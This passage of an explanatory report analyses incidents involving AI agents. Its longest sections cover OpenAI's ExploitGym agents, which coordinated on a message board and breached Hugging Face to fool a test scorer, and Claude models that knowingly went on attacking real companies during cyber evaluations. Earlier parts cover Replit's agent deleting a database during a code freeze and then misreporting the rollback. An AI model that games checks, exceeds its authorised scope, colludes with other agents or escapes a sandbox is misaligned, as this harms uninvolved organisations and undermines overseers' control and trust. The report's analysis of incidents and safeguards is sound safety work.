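The oldest method is a file called robots.txt, in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, so in 2026 Wikimedia introduced enforceable limits on how many requests a program can make to its APIs, the interfaces through which software retrieves data. A program that identifies itself more reliably may make more requests. Companies that want very large amounts of data are supposed to use a separate service, Wikimedia Enterprise.

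Honest crawler operators have a reason to identify themselves, because doing so gets them a higher limit. Reporters had no such reason to declare AI use on curl's form, since admitting it gained them nothing and risked a ban.

A name alone proves little, because any program can claim to be a well-known crawler. HTTP Message Signatures, a published internet standard, offers stronger proof:

1. The operator creates a private key and a matching public key.
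2. The crawler uses the private key to sign selected parts of each request.
3. The website checks the signature with the public key.
4. If anyone has altered those parts, or signed them with another key, the check fails.

curl added experimental support for such signatures in 2026. An IETF working group is developing Web Bot Auth, a way for crawlers and agents to identify themselves with them. A valid signature shows who holds the key. It doesn't limit how many pages the crawler downloads, but the website can hold the operator to account or block all its requests at once.

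*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider set of tools. These are shared systems outside the agents that would connect an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, shape how agents interact, and detect and undo harm. Examples include agent IDs, separate channels for agents' traffic, incident reports and rollbacks. An agent ID might have helped Wikimedia find out sooner who was putting load on its query service, and a dependable rollback would have saved Lemkin from recovering his data by hand.

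Some coordination needs only an agreement between two parties. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how a curl maintainer enrolled the project in Anthropic's scanning service at the end of October 2026. The first automated message arrived on 5 November. The maintainers now know who is sending these reports and whom to contact if there are too many, although they still have to check each one.

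There are few measurements of how widely operators follow such rules. Wikimedia's 25 percent is the best figure from a large website, but it covers only the violations the foundation detects. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most did not tell users or third parties by default that they were AI. At curl, voluntary disclosure lasted three or four reports.

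### Are these ordinary software faults?

A sceptic could accept all of these cases but deny that they have much to do with AI. Badly written crawlers overloaded websites long before language models existed. People sent curl worthless reports in the hope of a reward, and LWN's article on the project blamed humans more than AI. Programmers have also deleted production databases by hand. The remedies (rate limits, narrow permissions, backups and review by a second person) also predate AI agents.

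The sceptic is mostly right about crawlers. A typical crawler follows fixed instructions, and AI mainly increased the number of companies that wanted the data. The bug reports are a mixed case, because a person usually decides to send one, but AI greatly reduced the effort of writing one that experts have to take seriously.

The argument works less well for agents, whose actions aren't fixed in advance. One trial of Warlock Red beside a radio would probably have been enough to show the interference. Similarly, a script that deletes a database in a test will do so again under the same conditions, so the programmer can correct it. But an agent may handle the same task differently the next time. If it does something destructive in one run out of 1,000, a team that tries it 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in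 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Running 3,000 trials is feasible because software can run them much faster than soldiers can test jammers. But the result applies only to the tasks and tools in the trials. A new version of the model may behave differently, just as new settings could change which radios a jammer blocked, and users give agents tasks that no tester thought of. Wikimedia's engineers could estimate how many queries researchers and librarians would send, but they could not predict what another company's agents would look up.

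Written instructions are also a weaker safeguard for an agent than for ordinary software. Lemkin told the agent to observe a code freeze, but it was still able to make the forbidden changes. Permissions that block deletion and limits on requests work however the agent behaves. The agent also gave a wrong answer about the rollback, and a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

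Amazon has a good case that access controls should have prevented the Kiro incident, but its comparison with any other developer tool omits that an agent's actions are harder to predict than a fixed script's. An engineer who gives a script too much access can read it to see what it will do with that access, but has to assume that an agent may at some point use every permission it has.

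## AI agents that reached outside systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Before releasing a new model, both companies measure how well it can attack computers, and they switch off some safeguards to see everything it can do. The tests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to keep the agents away from real systems.

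### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

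The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant each to work alone. A researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files from 8 to 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

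Those 1,200 were at most 6 percent of all the agents in the test. But once the attack had started, almost every agent on the board took part, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had already been active there for some hours. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards turned off.

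According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server units that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over one customer's application at a cloud company and used another company's customer account to store files.

Hugging Face's staff had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. They found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. Like Warlock, AI providers' guardrails blocked people on the friendly side along with the threat, because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker. The staff instead ran a freely downloadable Chinese model on their own hardware.

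### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's sandbox let agents install software through an internal service. The company assumed that this would not let them reach the open internet or contact one another. By the time of the attack, its staff had seen evidence against both assumptions.

| Date in 2026 | What staff at OpenAI learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | No response reported |
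| 27 June | An alarm led responders to ExploitGym agents, which were using a message board | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded the software service and gained administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alarm showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Investigated and stopped the test |
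| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced | Told Hugging Face |

The main break-in began on 11 July, more than six weeks after the first observation and two weeks after the first alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several of the warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

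The June alarm concerned activity inside OpenAI's research network, which may have made it look like a nuisance rather than a danger to anyone else. Even after the July outage, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The Army had a similar problem with Warlock Red. Its testers found that the jammer silenced radios, but their advice did not seem to reach many of the crews.

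Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the main break-in began, and only because an alarm about its own systems led staff to the stolen credentials.

### What the agents were after

The first accounts described the agents as looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported this in July, and OpenAI's technical report also says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to know how the test's automatic scorer worked. By its account, the attack developed like this:

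1. Many agents had tasks that they could not solve in the intended way.
2. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out a forbidden way to produce the required answers.
3. From a published paper about ExploitGym, they inferred that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained like this.
4. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and searched Hugging Face for information about it.

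The agents attacked a real company to get past a check that OpenAI had not set up. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified about 60 percent as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 percent as mainly interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and it found the two motives hard to tell apart. The order of events is better evidence for METR's interpretation, because agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them.

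Impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible, more than the 22 percent that no model has solved. Both figures could be right if models reached some answers in ways the creators had not intended.

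The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

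OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. When the tools for a task were missing or broken, agents had sometimes succeeded by probing the surrounding computer systems, and training had rewarded them for it. This probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the experimental model. OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

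METR's investigation was only partly independent. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but could not rule it out. Its findings on the number of agents and messages are firmer than those on motive because they are based on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' work. Most of those records had small gaps.

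### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the experimental model. It then began limiting research systems' network connections and adding a second, independent layer of isolation around risky tests, so that one unknown flaw could no longer let agents out.

The company also extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to cover training and testing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

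OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company built the current version knowing what this attack looked like. In June the existing alarm worked, but responders decided to let the test run, so the 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly than a better alarm does.

OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products. With these in place, agents in early experiments attacked outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. At that rate, about seven agents would have joined the July attack instead of 700. But one agent's discovery could spread to all the others through a message board, so harm might not fall in proportion.

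### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

In each test, Claude had to find a secret piece of text by breaking into a fictional target. Its instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but machines in it were connected to the internet. The environment belonged to Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests for Anthropic. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had noticed the connection.

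Three different models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 caused the most serious breach. The fictional company in its test shared a name with a real website, and in four runs the model broke into the real company. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
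- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Its reasoning had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that this was a simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

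The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic saw a possible sign that more advanced models behave better. It also warned against drawing much from three cases that were not designed as a comparison. Each model faced a different test, and the evidence that the target was real may have been clearer in the last one.

Anthropic first described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend, since the models had followed instructions that gave them false information. A case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, weakened this explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and that the model still took unauthorised actions online. The model did not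 escape its sandbox, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that by 31 August Anthropic was blaming weak operational security and two faults in the models, which had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Each of these statements put more of the responsibility on the models than the first had, and they are more credible because they are less flattering to the company.

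Anthropic stopped its cyber tests as soon as it found the first suspicious records. Reuters reported that outside firms' tests of unreleased models stayed suspended for several weeks and had resumed by 31 August with new safeguards. The company also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and planned new rules for outside testers. It said that about 150 product engineers were working mainly on security, but Gizmodo noted that the reassignment began in early April, so it was not a response to the July findings.

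### Discovery and the Medicare portal

A crew notices at once when its radio goes silent, even if it takes much longer to identify the jammer as the cause, but an AI agent's intrusion may have no visible effect. Anthropic's earliest case occurred in April, and the company found it about three months later. Two of the three affected organisations had not detected anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

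In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had learned of the access by August, after the attack became public, and reported it to the Australian government in September.

OpenAI learned of the access one to three months after it happened, and may then have taken anywhere from a day to two months to report it, depending on the exact dates. The reporting delay matters because an organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't check its records or replace its passwords until somebody tells it. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, and Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations three days after identifying its cases.

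### Side effects and exceeded scope

A simple check of the surroundings would probably have prevented both Anthropic's breaches and the jammers' interference. The models broke into real systems in about one run in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, testers would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one breach. But they could have found the open connection by trying to load one public website from the test machine, just as the Army could have found the interference by switching on a Warlock jammer beside a radio.

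OpenAI had put more barriers around its agents, and they got out through an unknown flaw. A quick check would have shown that the connection was closed. OpenAI's assumption resembles the Army's in a different way, because people inside the organisation had already seen that it was wrong.

In both cases, much of the harm also fell on outsiders who had not agreed to be involved. Hugging Face's engineers were drawn into an OpenAI test, and Iraqi ambulance crews lost their communications when a convoy passed.

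The comparison with jammers fails because the agents went beyond their assigned task. A jammer that blocks a friendly radio is working as designed, and the blocked radio is a side effect. The load that crawlers put on websites is also a side effect of their intended function, downloading pages. But ExploitGym's instructions allowed only a specific attack on a specific program, and the agents broke into Hugging Face. Replit's coding agent had also exceeded its scope when it deleted a database during a code freeze.

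Some cases fall in between. The table shows separately whether each system kept to its task and whether checking its surroundings would have prevented the harm.

| Case | Did it keep to its task? | Would checking the surroundings have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Warlock Red and friendly radios | Yes | Probably, with one trial beside a radio |
| Anthropic's research model | Largely, until it concluded that the target was real and stopped | Yes, by finding the open connection |
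| Mythos 5 and the software package | Doubtful, since its reasoning had recognised the danger | Yes, by finding the open connection |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | No, once it had recognised that the company was real | Yes, by finding the open connection |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | No | Not by a simple check, because the flaw was unknown |
| Mythos 5 at the UK institute | No | No, because the testers had opened the connection on purpose |

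A tester can check a jammer for side effects by listing the equipment that will be near it and trying each item in turn. The list may be long, but distance limits it. An AI agent on the internet can reach a company on another continent as easily as one nearby, and it may search for targets, as Anthropic's research model did when it scanned 9,000 of them. Testers could have confirmed that OpenAI's agents were compatible with the software service they were supposed to use without considering Hugging Face.

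Testing one agent at a time would also have missed much of the danger. METR believes that the agents on the message board achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. Similarly, the Warlock Green and Warlock Red jammers disabled each other only when soldiers used them together. Their makers could have tested the pair by switching both on, but OpenAI would have had to test a large group of agents that it never intended to work together.

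Developers can instead test what agents do when something in their environment is wrong. Anthropic's pre-release checks now include a misconfigured test with no permitted solution, to see whether a model gives up or looks elsewhere. OpenAI now measures how often agents taking ExploitGym attack infrastructure outside their task. Neither test requires developers to list everyone the agents might harm, but Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.
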